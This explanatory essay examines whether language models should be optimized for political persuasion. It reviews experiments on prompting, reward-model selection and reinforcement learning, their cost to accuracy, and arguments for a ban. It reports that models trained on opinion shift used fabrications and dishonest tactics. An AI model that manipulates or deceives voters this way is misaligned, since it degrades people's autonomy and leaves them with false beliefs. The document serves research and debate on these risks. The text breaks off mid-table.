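# Should language models ever be optimized for political persuasion?

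## What it means to optimize a language model for political persuasion

Optimizing a language model for political persuasion means choosing its training, prompts or replies according to how much they change people's political opinions. A language model is a program that has learned to produce text from large amounts of existing text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. Developers mostly train these models to be useful, for example by answering questions, fixing code or writing letters. Changing someone's opinion is a different goal, and people disagree about whether anyone should ever optimize a model for it in politics.

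The question has become a practical one. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that hundreds of millions of people talk with general-purpose chatbots each week, and some of those conversations concern politics. Campaigns have also begun using models to influence voters. Vector Political, an American firm that serves Democrats, has sent over 3 million text messages this election cycle and held more than 35,000 conversations, one of its partners says in CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find* (Myers and Rosenbluth, 2025) describes two large experiments, in one of which a short chat moved voters about four times as much as a television advertisement. David Rand, a Cornell professor who worked on both, says in the article that he expects the next innovations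 in campaigning to come from this use of chatbots.

### How researchers score persuasion

The score comes from a randomized experiment. Participants rate their agreement with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100. Some of them then talk with a model that has instructions to win them over, while a control group has no such conversation, and afterwards everyone rates the statement again. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, in percentage points (pp). If the control group ends at 50 and the other group at 59, the effect is 9 pp. (This does not mean that 9% of people changed sides. Everyone may have moved a little, or a few people a lot.)

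*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, across 707 political issues. The average version moved opinion by 9.4 percentage points. In 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, models moved opinion 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. So the shift right after the conversation, which is the easiest measure for a developer to train against, is largely short-lived.

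### From prompts to reinforcement learning

Someone with such a score can use it to shape a model by at least four methods, some of which change the model more deeply than others.

Prompting changes only the instructions a model receives before the conversation. The 2025 experiments compared eight prompts. The plainest was an instruction to be as persuasive as possible, while others described a strategy, such as telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values, or supplying facts and evidence. The prompt to supply facts and evidence did best, at 10.6 pp compared with 8.3 pp for the plain instruction. Some strategies did worse than the plain instruction, including deep canvassing, in which the canvasser first draws out the voter's own views. Vector says it has trained its agents to do deep canvassing. Picking a prompt because it scored best is a form of optimization, even though it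 doesn't change the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and anyone with access to a chatbot can do it.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of texts. Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned two open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first study. This increased persuasion by 0.26 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero. One plausible reason, which the experiment did not test, is that some conversations succeed because the listener was already open to persuasion, so their text contains little that would make a model more persuasive.

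A reward model is a second model that scores candidate replies. To build one, the same researchers trained a version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 56,283 conversations, until it could predict from a conversation so far how much the listener would change their mind. At each turn the persuading model then wrote several candidate replies, and the software sent the one with the highest score:

$$y^* = \arg\max_{i \in \{1,\dots,k\}} r(x, y_i)$$

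Here *x* is the conversation so far, *y*₁ to *y*ₖ are the candidates, and *r* is the predicted change of mind. The researchers set *k* at 12 in one study and 20 in another. With 12 candidates per turn, the model writes 84 drafts in a seven-turn conversation, and the listener reads seven of them.

For example, suppose a voter is undecided about a ballot measure to make city buses free, and the model has written three replies in favor of it.

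| Candidate reply (invented) | Predicted opinion shift | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A: four claims, all of them true | +2.1 pp | 100% |
| B: eight claims, seven of them true | +3.4 pp | 88% |
| C: ten claims, six of them true | +3.9 pp | 60% |

The rule picks C, and would do so whether all ten claims were true or all ten were false, because the formula ignores the accuracy column. C's predicted shift is half a point larger than B's, but C gives the voter four false claims instead of one. The rule favors less accurate replies only if they also tend to score higher, which is roughly what the 2025 experiments found. A developer could subtract a penalty for inaccuracy from the score, and researchers have tried versions of this.

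Using a reward model to select among drafts raised the persuasive effect of the two open-weight models by 2.3 percentage points. The small model Llama-3.1-8B rose from about 6 points to about 9, level with an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average, perhaps because their drafts are similar, which gives the reward model less to choose between.

Reinforcement learning (RL) goes further, because it changes what the model is inclined to write in the first place. The model holds a conversation, receives a number for how it went, and training strengthens the behavior that earned high numbers. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, define that number as the listener's final belief minus the initial belief:

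$$\text{reward} = \mu_T - \mu_0$$

In this formula, μ is the probability that the listener assigns to the conclusion the persuader wants, and *T* is the last round. This kind of reward is outcome-only, meaning that it depends on how far the listener's belief moved and not on how the persuader moved it. The working version adds a small bonus for replies in the right format.

Wei and colleagues' main setting is a courtroom, drawn from records of criminal trials in London between 1674 and 1913. One language model plays the prosecutor and has three turns to argue for conviction from a fixed list of evidence, while another plays the juror. Before training, a small model, Qwen3-4B, raised a stubborn juror's probability of conviction from 10% by an average of 49 percentage points. After 100 training steps, it raised it by 86 points, out of a possible 90. These results show how strongly the method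 can increase whatever it measures, but because the juror is simulated, they are little guide to how far voters would move. A reward model can only choose among replies that the persuading model has already produced, whereas RL can make an initially rare tactic common. Wei and colleagues found that honest argument and several dishonest tactics were both associated with larger shifts in belief, and that the reward did not distinguish between them.

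Methods from prompting to RL can be ranked by how deeply they change the model, but their measured effects do not follow that order neatly. In the 2025 experiments, a good prompt increased persuasion about as much as the reward model did on open-weight models, and far more than fine-tuning did. Tailoring the argument to the individual listener, which worries many commentators most, added less than half a point.

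### Informing, persuading, manipulating and deceiving

Arguments about persuasive models often fail to distinguish four activities. In the free-bus example, a model informs the voter if it reports what the measure would cost and what happened in other cities, including unfavorable results, without aiming for a particular vote. It persuades if it selects its material to lead the voter to a particular conclusion. The model can use the same true sentence about ridership in either case.

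*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines persuasion broadly as influence that a person could in principle resist, and divides it into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion provides relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. If a model detects that a voter fears crime and keeps mentioning dark streets to sway her vote on transit fares, it manipulates her even if those streets really are dark.

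On their account, deception is manipulation that instills a false belief. For language models, this definition needs a condition about knowledge, because models also produce falsehoods without any sign of recognizing them as false. If a model cites a nonexistent study of free buses, the citation is a fabrication and lowers the model's accuracy, but it is deception only if the model had reason to know the study didn't exist. Wei and colleagues test for this by asking a model, outside the conversation, whether its claim is true.

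El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge that rational persuasion and manipulation are harder to separate in practice than in theory. They give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound evidence about exercise and shames the client about their body in the same session. They also distinguish between harm caused by the process of persuasion and harm caused by its outcome. Manipulation damages a person's autonomy whatever the outcome, while rational persuasion does not, though it can still lead someone with incomplete information to a bad decision.

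Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) sorts the main theories into three families. The first defines manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, often by staying hidden, but the target of a guilt trip can usually see it. The second defines it as trickery, which includes deception, but nagging and peer pressure need not trick anybody. The third defines it as pressure that stops short of coercion, which fits nagging well but misdirection badly. Someone can also manipulate people with only accurate information, by selecting what to present.

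Michael Klenk holds that a manipulator influences someone while disregarding whether the method reveals reasons to that person. A developer who selects replies only by predicted opinion shift seems to fit this description. The selected reply may contain excellent reasons, but the developer didn't choose it for them. On Klenk's view, the practice would then count as manipulative even when everything the voter reads is true. The definition from El-Sayed and colleagues applies to the output, so it could well class the same reply as rational persuasion.

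A defender of persuasive models has an answer to Klenk. In the 2025 experiments the methods that raised persuasion mostly did so by packing in more checkable claims, and claims of that sort, when they are true, look more like reasons than like tricks. The defender can also borrow from Shlomo Cohen, who argues that manipulation has no clear boundary and is not even typically bad. If Cohen is right, showing that a practice is manipulative does not yet show that it is wrong. Definitions will not settle the matter, then, and the facts about what optimized models actually say to people carry much of the weight. (Legal definitions are narrower than any of these.)

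### The uses in dispute

Political work with language models today is mostly drafting. Most firms in the American Association of Political Consultants use AI regularly, according to a survey reported in The American Prospect's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025), and one progressive group claims to have cut the time it spends drafting fundraising appeals by a third. When a candidate asks a chatbot for a speech, edits it and delivers it, the candidate takes responsibility for the argument and the audience knows whose it is. Helping with the speech counts as optimization for persuasion only if someone chose the model's training, prompt or drafts by how far they moved test audiences. In that case, much of the dispute about persuasive models applies to the speech too. El-Sayed and colleagues draw the boundary differently, including any campaign text that someone could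 send word for word and excluding general advice on how to persuade.

The central case is a model that argues a side directly with voters. In the American campaigns that KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026) describes, a person usually writes and sends the first text, and the model takes over when the voter replies. Vector, a vendor, reports that 5–10% of people respond and that 10–20% of those go on to ten or more texts. That is five to twenty long conversations per thousand people, a much smaller share than among the paid volunteers in the experiments. Convos, another vendor, told CBS News that its agent discusses only material the campaign has loaded. These firms describe giving a model instructions and an approved set of documents, which is far less optimization than RL on measured opinion change, though the tools for going further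 are in the published research.

Training can also make a model more influential unintentionally. Developers commonly have people rate a model's replies and then train the model toward the replies that raters liked. El-Sayed and colleagues note that this can teach a model to flatter and agree, and a chatbot that agrees with a voter may strengthen her opinion. Ordinary updates can also change how persuasive a model is. In a direct comparison by Hackenburg and colleagues, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 percentage points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, a larger gain than they got from their reward model. Outsiders can't see how OpenAI post-trains its models, so the cause of the difference can't be determined from the experiment. Training for approval falls outside the main dispute because its goal isn't persuasion. But it limits what a prohibition could achieve, since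 persuasive models would still exist even if nobody aimed to make them.

The dispute is therefore mainly about models that argue a political side with people, using training, prompts or replies chosen for their effect on opinion. But "ever" also covers research. Hackenburg and colleagues built persuasion-trained models to find out how much influence such models could have, and Wei and colleagues did so to study the dishonest tactics that the training encourages. Answering "never" would rule out both projects. The researchers do treat the materials as hazardous. For the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues released 24 example transcripts and withheld the rest under a policy of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced models. The policy is there partly to protect personal data and partly because transcripts with measured outcomes could be used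 to train new persuasion models, as 9,000 such conversations were in 2025.

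## What happens to accuracy when models are made more persuasive

In the largest experiments, most of the methods that made language models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. There were exceptions, and nobody has fully established why persuasion and inaccuracy go together. If false claims are what changes people's minds, a highly persuasive model needs them. But if they appear only because the model makes so many claims, a developer might be able to remove most of them and keep much of the persuasive effect.

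### How researchers checked the claims

Most of the evidence comes from the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which 19 models held more than 91,000 persuasive conversations. The researchers used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 checkable claims, such as figures for hospital waiting times. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate), and claims rated above 50 counted as accurate.

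A language model rated the messages for accuracy, so Hackenburg and colleagues compared its ratings with those of two professional fact-checkers on 198 messages. The correlation was 0.84 out of a maximum of 1, which is good enough for comparing large groups of conversations. But all 198 messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the test is weaker evidence of how accurately the checker rated the other 18 models. The correlation would also be just as high if the checker had a constant bias, such as rating every claim ten points too harshly, so the differences between conditions are more trustworthy than the absolute percentages.

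By this measure, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. The share varied a lot between models and between ways of using the same model.

### Which methods cost accuracy

Each row of this table compares one way of using a model with another. All the figures come from the 2025 experiments.

| Change | Persuasive effect | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt to supply facts and evidence, instead of other prompts (GPT-4o, March 2025 version) | +2.29 pp (average of all models, against the plain instruction) | −16 pp (from 78% to 62%) |
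| Reward model picks the replies (two Llama models) | +2.32 pp | −2.22 pp |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o, instead of the August 2024 version | +3.50 pp | −12.53 pp |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations (two Llama models) | +0.26 pp, not distinguishable from zero | +4.89 pp |
| Prompt to use fabricated information, instead of the facts prompt (Llama-3.1-405B) | −0.73 pp, not distinguishable from zero | −2.51 pp |

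The comparison of prompts is the easiest to interpret, because the researchers assigned prompts at random while keeping the model the same. The facts prompt called for high-quality evidence and did not encourage fabrication, yet it made the March 2025 version of GPT-4o 16 percentage points less accurate. The accuracy of GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model, also fell, from 70% to 56% in the second of the three studies and from 82% to 72% in the third.

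A likely explanation for the drop in accuracy is that a model has only so many solid facts in favor of a given policy, and makes weaker claims when it needs more. GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation under the facts prompt and fewer than 10 under the others. The older version of GPT-4o added fewer claims under the facts prompt and also lost less accuracy, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

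(GPT-4.5's figures also show how far the score can move for other reasons. With the facts prompt it scored 56% in one study and 72% in the next, a gap as wide as the largest effect of the prompt itself. Comparisons within a single study are safer than comparisons across studies.)

Selection by a reward model lowered accuracy much less, by about one point for each point of persuasion gained. It also added about one claim per conversation. In the third study, it added only about a third of a claim on commercial models, where it raised persuasion only slightly.

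The two versions of GPT-4o differ in accuracy by 12.53 points, but this result is harder to use in an argument about optimization because the cause is somewhere in OpenAI's undisclosed post-training. The comparison shows that persuasiveness and accuracy can move in opposite directions by a large amount, but not that optimizing for persuasion caused the loss of accuracy.

Two results don't fit a simple tradeoff between persuasion and accuracy. Fine-tuning made the Llama models almost five points more accurate, possibly because many of the conversations they learned from came from GPT-4o, a more accurate model. The other result is that building a larger model can increase both persuasion and accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues gave a set of open-weight models identical training for ordinary conversation, so that they differed mainly in scale. Among these models, a tenfold increase in training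 computation was associated with 1.83 percentage points more persuasion, and the larger models were also reliably more accurate.

That relationship did not hold among commercial models, each of which had its own post-training. GPT-4.5's share of inaccurate claims was about 13 percentage points higher than that of GPT-3.5, a much smaller model that OpenAI had released more than two years earlier. In the second study, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same as for Llama-3.1-8B, which can run on a laptop. A more capable model won't necessarily be accurate when it persuades, and accuracy seems to depend a good deal on post-training.

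The reward model raised the persuasiveness of fine-tuned and ordinary Llama models by similar amounts. If the effects on accuracy add up in the same way, a model with both fine-tuning and the reward model would be about 2.6 points more persuasive and 2.7 points more accurate than the original. This estimate only adds two averages, but it suggests that adding the reward model could make a fine-tuned model less accurate while still leaving it more accurate than the original.

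### The most persuasive combination

A campaign that wanted as much influence as possible would combine several methods. To estimate the effect, Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to predict how persuasive each combination of language model, prompt, post-training and personalization would be. Each conversation's prediction came from a version of the statistical model fitted to other conversations, which stops lucky results from inflating the estimate. The 500 conversations with the highest predictions moved opinion by 15.9 percentage points on average, compared with 9.4 points for the average condition. Among people who initially opposed the position, the effect was 26.1 points.

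Hackenburg and colleagues report that these conversations contained 22.5 checkable claims on average, of which 30.0% were inaccurate. The average across all conditions was 5.6 claims, of which 16.0% were inaccurate. Multiplying the two numbers gives a rough count of the inaccurate claims that a listener hears in one conversation:

$$22.5 \times 0.300 \approx 6.8 \qquad\qquad 5.6 \times 0.160 \approx 0.9$$

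(An earlier preprint of the same study gave 22.1 claims and 29.7%, which comes to about 6.6.)

When the model was made more persuasive, the listener heard about seven and a half times as many false claims. The number of claims quadrupled while the error rate nearly doubled, so the increase came more from the number of claims than from the higher error rate. The number of accurate claims also rose, from about 4.7 to about 15.8. The listener therefore heard about eleven more true claims and six more false ones, which gives both defenders and critics of persuasive models evidence to cite. How to weigh the two depends partly on whether the listener can tell true claims from false ones.

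### Whether false claims do the persuading

Hackenburg and colleagues note that their main results fit two explanations. Inaccurate claims might help a model persuade, for example because an invented statistic can be more striking than a real one, or they might be a byproduct of something else that persuades. The researchers lean toward the second explanation and think the number of claims may be what persuades. When they compared prompts, each additional claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.30 percentage points more persuasion. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasion across all conditions, and for 75% among commercial models.

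The second study also directly tested whether falsehood makes a model more persuasive. Some participants talked with a version of Llama-3.1-405B instructed to use fabricated information. It made more inaccurate claims than the version with the ordinary facts prompt, and its persuasive effect was 0.73 percentage points lower, a difference that could easily be chance.

This test is weaker than it sounds because the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, or a quarter of a claim in a conversation with ten. Even if false claims were much more persuasive than true ones, such a small increase would barely change people's opinions. The result is evidence that telling a model to lie is not an easy way to make it more persuasive, but we can infer little from it about what would happen if half the claims were invented.

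In a second analysis, which covers much more of the data, the researchers used every condition in the experiments to test whether those with more inaccurate claims were more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. They found no evidence of this in any of the three studies. The analysis compares averages and can't rule out other differences between the conditions, but its result agrees with that of the fabrication test.

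The byproduct account is therefore the better supported of the two, but false claims can still persuade listeners under it. If the total number of claims is what counts, a false claim persuades about as much as a true one. At the average of 0.30 pp per claim, deleting the 6.8 false claims from the most persuasive conversations without replacing them would reduce a 15.9 pp effect by about 2 pp. That estimate could be well off, because it takes a slope from comparisons between prompts and applies it to single claims. If it is roughly right, a developer could give up the false claims and keep most of the persuasion. Researchers have begun to test whether training can achieve this in practice.

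### Newer models against expert humans

The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues used newer models and compared them with people. Between October 2025 and May 2026, 6,923 participants had 18,978 text conversations with a human persuader or one of six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was a person or a model. The three experiments on opinions covered ten British policy issues, which the debaters chose as the ones they could argue best.

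| Human persuaders | Number | AI's lead in persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online participants | 132 | 8.2 pp |
| Top performers in a four-round persuasion tournament | 87 | 5.6 pp |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 4.6 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 5.9 pp |

In a fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked with Claude Opus 4.6 gave 14.7 pence more on average than those who had talked with professional canvassers.

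The number of claims again seems to explain much of the difference. The models wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the models to roughly human length and speed, the models made about 12 claims per conversation instead of about 37, and did no better than debaters who had practiced against the AI. Shorter, slower messages may also give people more time to think of objections, but participants' ratings suggest that the main loss was information. The restriction lowered their ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned by about 12 points each, and their ratings of how understood they felt by about 7.

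Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims per conversation explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. If listeners discounted false claims, the number of accurate claims should have been the better predictor. The gap is weak evidence on its own, because 13 groups is a small sample and the two counts overlap heavily, but it is consistent with the 2025 result that a false claim persuades about as well as a true one.

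The participants' own ratings help explain why. After each conversation, they rated how far they felt their partner had "lied or made things up". This rating had almost no correlation (0.05) with the actual share of inaccurate claims. Inaccurate claims were also linked as strongly as accurate ones to participants' feeling that they had learned a lot.

Listeners are unlikely to keep persuasive models accurate. A developer who scores replies by how much they change opinions is relying on listeners' reactions, which contain almost no information about accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that accuracy will depend more on the people who build and deploy the models than on the audience.

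The same experiments weaken the claim that persuasive models must be inaccurate. Some of the six models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. All six had the same instruction to persuade by supplying information, so the differences came from the models themselves. A campaign that replaced its human texters with one of the more accurate models might reduce the share of its claims that are false. It could still increase the number of false claims each voter receives, because the models make so many more claims.

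However, the 2026 experiments don't test whether making a model more persuasive makes it less accurate. That would require varying the same model's persuasiveness and measuring its accuracy each time, as the 2025 experiments did with prompts and reward models. The 2026 experiments didn't vary the models' training for persuasion. A model that was more accurate than the humans might have been more accurate still with a plainer prompt, and might become less accurate if optimized further for persuasion. The evidence therefore supports only the claim that several ways of increasing persuasion lowered accuracy, by about 2 to 16 points, in models available by the spring of 2025. Newer models differ enough that the loss, if there is one, has to be measured for each.

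How much the false claims matter also depends on how long people believe them. The 2025 experiments found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect on opinion remained after one month. In the newer experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 2,782 participants answered again about their political opinions after five to ten months, and only about a seventh of the models' effect remained among them. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, which is indistinguishable from zero. So a critic can't assume that one conversation changes a voter's mind permanently. But the follow-up doesn't show whether participants still believed the false claims, because it asked only about their opinions. Someone could easily return to her old view of a policy and keep repeating a made-up figure about it. Repeated conversations could also renew the effect, which the researchers list as a question for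 future work.

### Different error rates for different candidates

A developer might try to solve the problem by telling the model to be truthful. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) told their chatbots to be respectful and stick to facts, while adapting their arguments to each participant's stated preferences. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. A conversation raised support for the chatbot's candidate by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, according to Vargiu and Nai (2025) in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues ran similar experiments before elections in Canada and Poland, and on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs, where the effects reached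 double digits.

Most of the chatbots' statements were accurate, but some were false despite the instruction. Across countries and models, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones.

Vargiu and Nai suggest that models contain more information about some political positions than others, and that the gaps show when the models are used to persuade. Alternatively, the models may have learned from campaign material that was less accurate on one side, or the fact-checking may have favored one side's sources. These explanations would call for different remedies, and the difference in ratings isn't enough to show which is right. An average accuracy score can also hide a political imbalance. If two opposing campaigns used the same model with the same instructions, voters could hear more false claims from one campaign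 than from the other, even if neither had asked for any.

### What the accuracy figures leave out

The participants in these experiments were mostly paid online workers. The key results hardly changed when the researchers weighted the 2025 sample to match the British population by age, sex and education, which is some evidence that using these participants doesn't distort the comparisons between methods. The size of the effects in a real campaign is less certain, because conversations in the experiments lasted nine minutes on average in 2025 and a median of fourteen minutes in 2026. A voter who replies twice to a campaign's text message will read far fewer than 22 claims, and so fewer false ones, and will probably change her mind less.

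The accuracy score also counts all errors equally. Suppose a model says a bus scheme cut car traffic by 12% when the real figure was 5%, and in another conversation cites a study that doesn't exist. If the checker rates both claims below 50, each counts as one inaccurate claim, although the second could mislead a voter much more. The automated checker can also be wrong about the claims that matter in politics, where sources disagree or many web pages repeat the same mistake. The researchers compared its overall ratings with those of professional fact-checkers, but didn't report a separate comparison for contested claims.

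These experiments measured whether the models' claims were true, but not what the models left out. A model arguing for free city buses could make eight true claims about ridership and traffic, never mention the cost, and score 100%. Since the models were instructed to argue for one side, such omissions were probably common, and listeners can't notice a missing fact any more easily than a false one. A model could therefore become more accurate by this measure and still give voters a one-sided picture of the issue.

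## The case for never doing it

On the strictest view, no developer or campaign should ever optimize a model for political persuasion, however good the cause or accurate the model, because the method itself is objectionable. Someone who holds this view can still accept a chatbot that explains a ballot measure or drafts a speech at a candidate's request.

Several researchers and developers hold parts of this view. OpenAI came close to "never" in its first description of how its models should behave, which included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind," according to the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. By October 2025 the rule in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) was narrower. Models must not help manipulate the political views of particular people or demographic groups, but they may write a persuasive speech for a candidate if it addresses a broad audience. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*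 (2026) describes a model that changes beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and respects people's right to reach their own conclusions. The model may still write a one-sided essay for a user who wants one. Vargiu and Nai, who study political communication at the University of Amsterdam, want regulation to cover how developers train and optimize models as well as what the models say, and they expect future campaign rules to limit political outreach.

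None of these positions is a total ban, so the case for one has to draw on arguments that people mostly make for narrower rules. *DeliberationBench* (2026), a proposed test of how models influence their users' views, lists three of the concerns behind these arguments: influence unconnected to the truth, a loss of personal autonomy, and political bias that shifts support undemocratically. Another argument is about competition between campaigns.

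### A score that ignores truth

A campaign that keeps whichever replies change opinions most has no reason to prefer a true reply to an equally persuasive false one. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in his essay *On Bullshit*, used that word for speech whose speaker doesn't care whether it is true. A liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it, whereas a bullshitter says whatever serves the purpose. If it is wrong to address voters in that spirit, and optimizing for persuasion is a way of doing so, then optimizing for persuasion is wrong. (The indifference belongs to whoever chose the score. A language model may have no attitude to truth at all, and the argument doesn't need it to have one.)

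Indifference to truth can do harm because true claims don't always persuade best. When Wei and colleagues trained two small models only on how far a simulated listener's belief moved, the models produced more than four times as many fabrications per game as before. Real listeners barely notice false claims, so their reactions wouldn't correct this. *DeliberationBench* raises the concern that if this kind of influence crowds out sources that broadly follow the truth, such as competent reporting, voters may collectively make worse decisions.

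One reply is that advertisers and advocates show much the same indifference to truth. A campaign may test several versions of a television advertisement and air the one that sways a focus group most. A defense lawyer argues for acquittal whatever she privately believes. Few people want to prohibit either practice, so this indifference can't be enough to justify a ban.

A supporter of the ban can point out that courtroom advocacy and advertising come with safeguards. A lawyer faces opposing counsel and rules of evidence, and anyone can record a television advertisement and check it. In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act also prohibits deceptive practices in commerce, though it generally doesn't cover campaign speech. In a private conversation with a chatbot, no opponent is present and each voter hears something different.

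But these are differences in oversight, which a campaign could reduce by letting outsiders inspect its conversations. A developer could also make the score depend on accuracy, and would then no longer be indifferent to truth. The argument is therefore strong against a reward based only on outcomes, but much weaker against a score that penalizes false claims, provided that the penalty works.

### A voter's judgment as a number

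The autonomy argument starts from the idea that a citizen should form her own political opinions. She can take information and arguments from anyone, but she decides what they are worth. A campaign that optimizes for persuasion treats that decision only as a number to increase. If her support for free buses rises from 40 to 55, the campaign records the same 15-point gain whether she weighed the ridership figures or got tired of objecting. Treating her judgment this way fails to respect it, even if she happens to receive good reasons.

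Anthropic notes that because Claude talks with so many people at once, nudging them toward its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. A persuasive neighbor might influence one street, but people on the next street hear from someone else. A single optimized model could push millions of people in the same direction with the same few techniques.

The best answer to this argument is that giving people reasons respects their judgment. The prompt that worked best in the 2025 experiments was an instruction for models to supply facts and evidence, which a voter can examine and reject. Canvassers also hope to change minds, and their managers count how many they change. If a voter accepts good evidence, her reasoning is no worse because a campaign counted her as persuaded.

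However, reasons help people only if they have time to consider them. In the 2026 experiments, the models made more than two checkable claims a minute. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that this pace could overwhelm people with information and leave them unable to tell what matters most. Anthropic suggests, as a rough test, that influence is suspect if the persuader wouldn't be comfortable disclosing it or expects the other person to be upset on finding out. Some voters would surely be upset to learn that software had picked each reply from a dozen drafts for its predicted effect on them. Others wouldn't mind, and a campaign could tell everyone in advance. So the test supports a duty to disclose the method more clearly than it supports a ban.

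People can also ask to be persuaded. In one example in OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a 41-year-old father of two who is thinking of voting for Candidate X asks the model to change his view. The approved answer gives him relevant information and general arguments for the other candidate, but doesn't tailor them to him. OpenAI's reason is that if the model complied fully, anyone could get around the rule against tailored persuasion by pretending to be the person they want to manipulate. Because he made the request himself, the autonomy argument doesn't rule out granting it. That argument applies mainly to persuasion people haven't asked for, which includes most of what campaigns send.

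### Who decides what the model will argue

A few companies supply the most capable models, and each can decide which positions its models will argue for. If those models change many votes, a supplier could tilt an election by helping one side more than the other, and voters couldn't vote the supplier out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that equal access wouldn't solve this. Even if every campaign could use the best model, the company that controls it would still have that power. Supporters of a ban conclude that nobody should optimize models for political persuasion.

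AI companies already set different limits on what their models will argue for. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, tested whether models would try to persuade people on harmful topics such as radicalization and child sexual abuse. Recent GPT and Claude models almost never complied, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. Hardly anyone wants a model to argue for those things, but a company that can block them could block arguments about rent control in the same way. In a 2026 position paper described in LMU's *The other side of AI safety*, Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann similarly warn that safety methods could also suppress legitimate questions about history and politics.

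A supplier could favor one side without intending to. PsyPost's *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* reports a study in which models tended to adopt the ideology of the companies and countries that built them. Suppliers also differ in how well their models persuade. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared models from four companies and found Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. If the supplier of the most persuasive model turned a campaign away, that campaign might have to use a noticeably less persuasive one.

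But refusing to argue is also a choice with political effects. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* quotes OpenAI's similar claim that "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda." If no model will argue for a ballot measure, the side with more money for advertisements and canvassers keeps its advantage. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025) concludes that true political neutrality is impossible for AI, though developers can approximate it.

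Models can also influence people without any instruction to persuade. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* describes an early 2024 experiment in which several models talked about politics and included their "own subjective thoughts". People of all political orientations became up to two percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden. When Lin, Czarnek and colleagues told chatbots to persuade people, the chatbots moved support for a candidate by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. The two measures differ, but the results are close enough to suggest that a ban on deliberate optimization would still leave suppliers with a good deal of influence over elections.

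This reply is stronger against a ban on political discussion than against a ban on optimization. If only optimization were banned, a model could still give anyone who asks the best case for each side, which is what Anthropic wants Claude to do for most viewpoints. Outsiders could measure any remaining bias, and the company could try to reduce it. The power argument also depends on a few suppliers staying ahead. If campaigns could get an equally persuasive open-weight model, no company could veto their positions, though the other objections to using it would remain.

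### The race between campaigns

Competition could push campaigns into using persuasive models that all of them would rather do without. They have a reason to use them, since *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* found that models persuaded people better than actual campaign advertisements did. El and Zou (2025) argue in *Moloch's Bargain* that the likely result is a race to the bottom. In their view, organizations have strong incentives to optimize models for an audience and much weaker incentives to keep them safe, because the public suffers most of the harm from false claims.

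A simple game shows how this could happen. Campaigns A and B each choose whether to optimize a model for persuasion. A campaign that optimizes takes 3 points of support from its rival but loses money and public trust that it values at 1 point. A voter who talks with both campaigns hears one false claim from each campaign that doesn't optimize and seven from each that does. These numbers are invented, although one and seven are close to the average number of false claims in ordinary and maximally persuasive conversations, respectively, in the 2025 experiments.

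| | B holds back | B optimizes |
|---|---|---|
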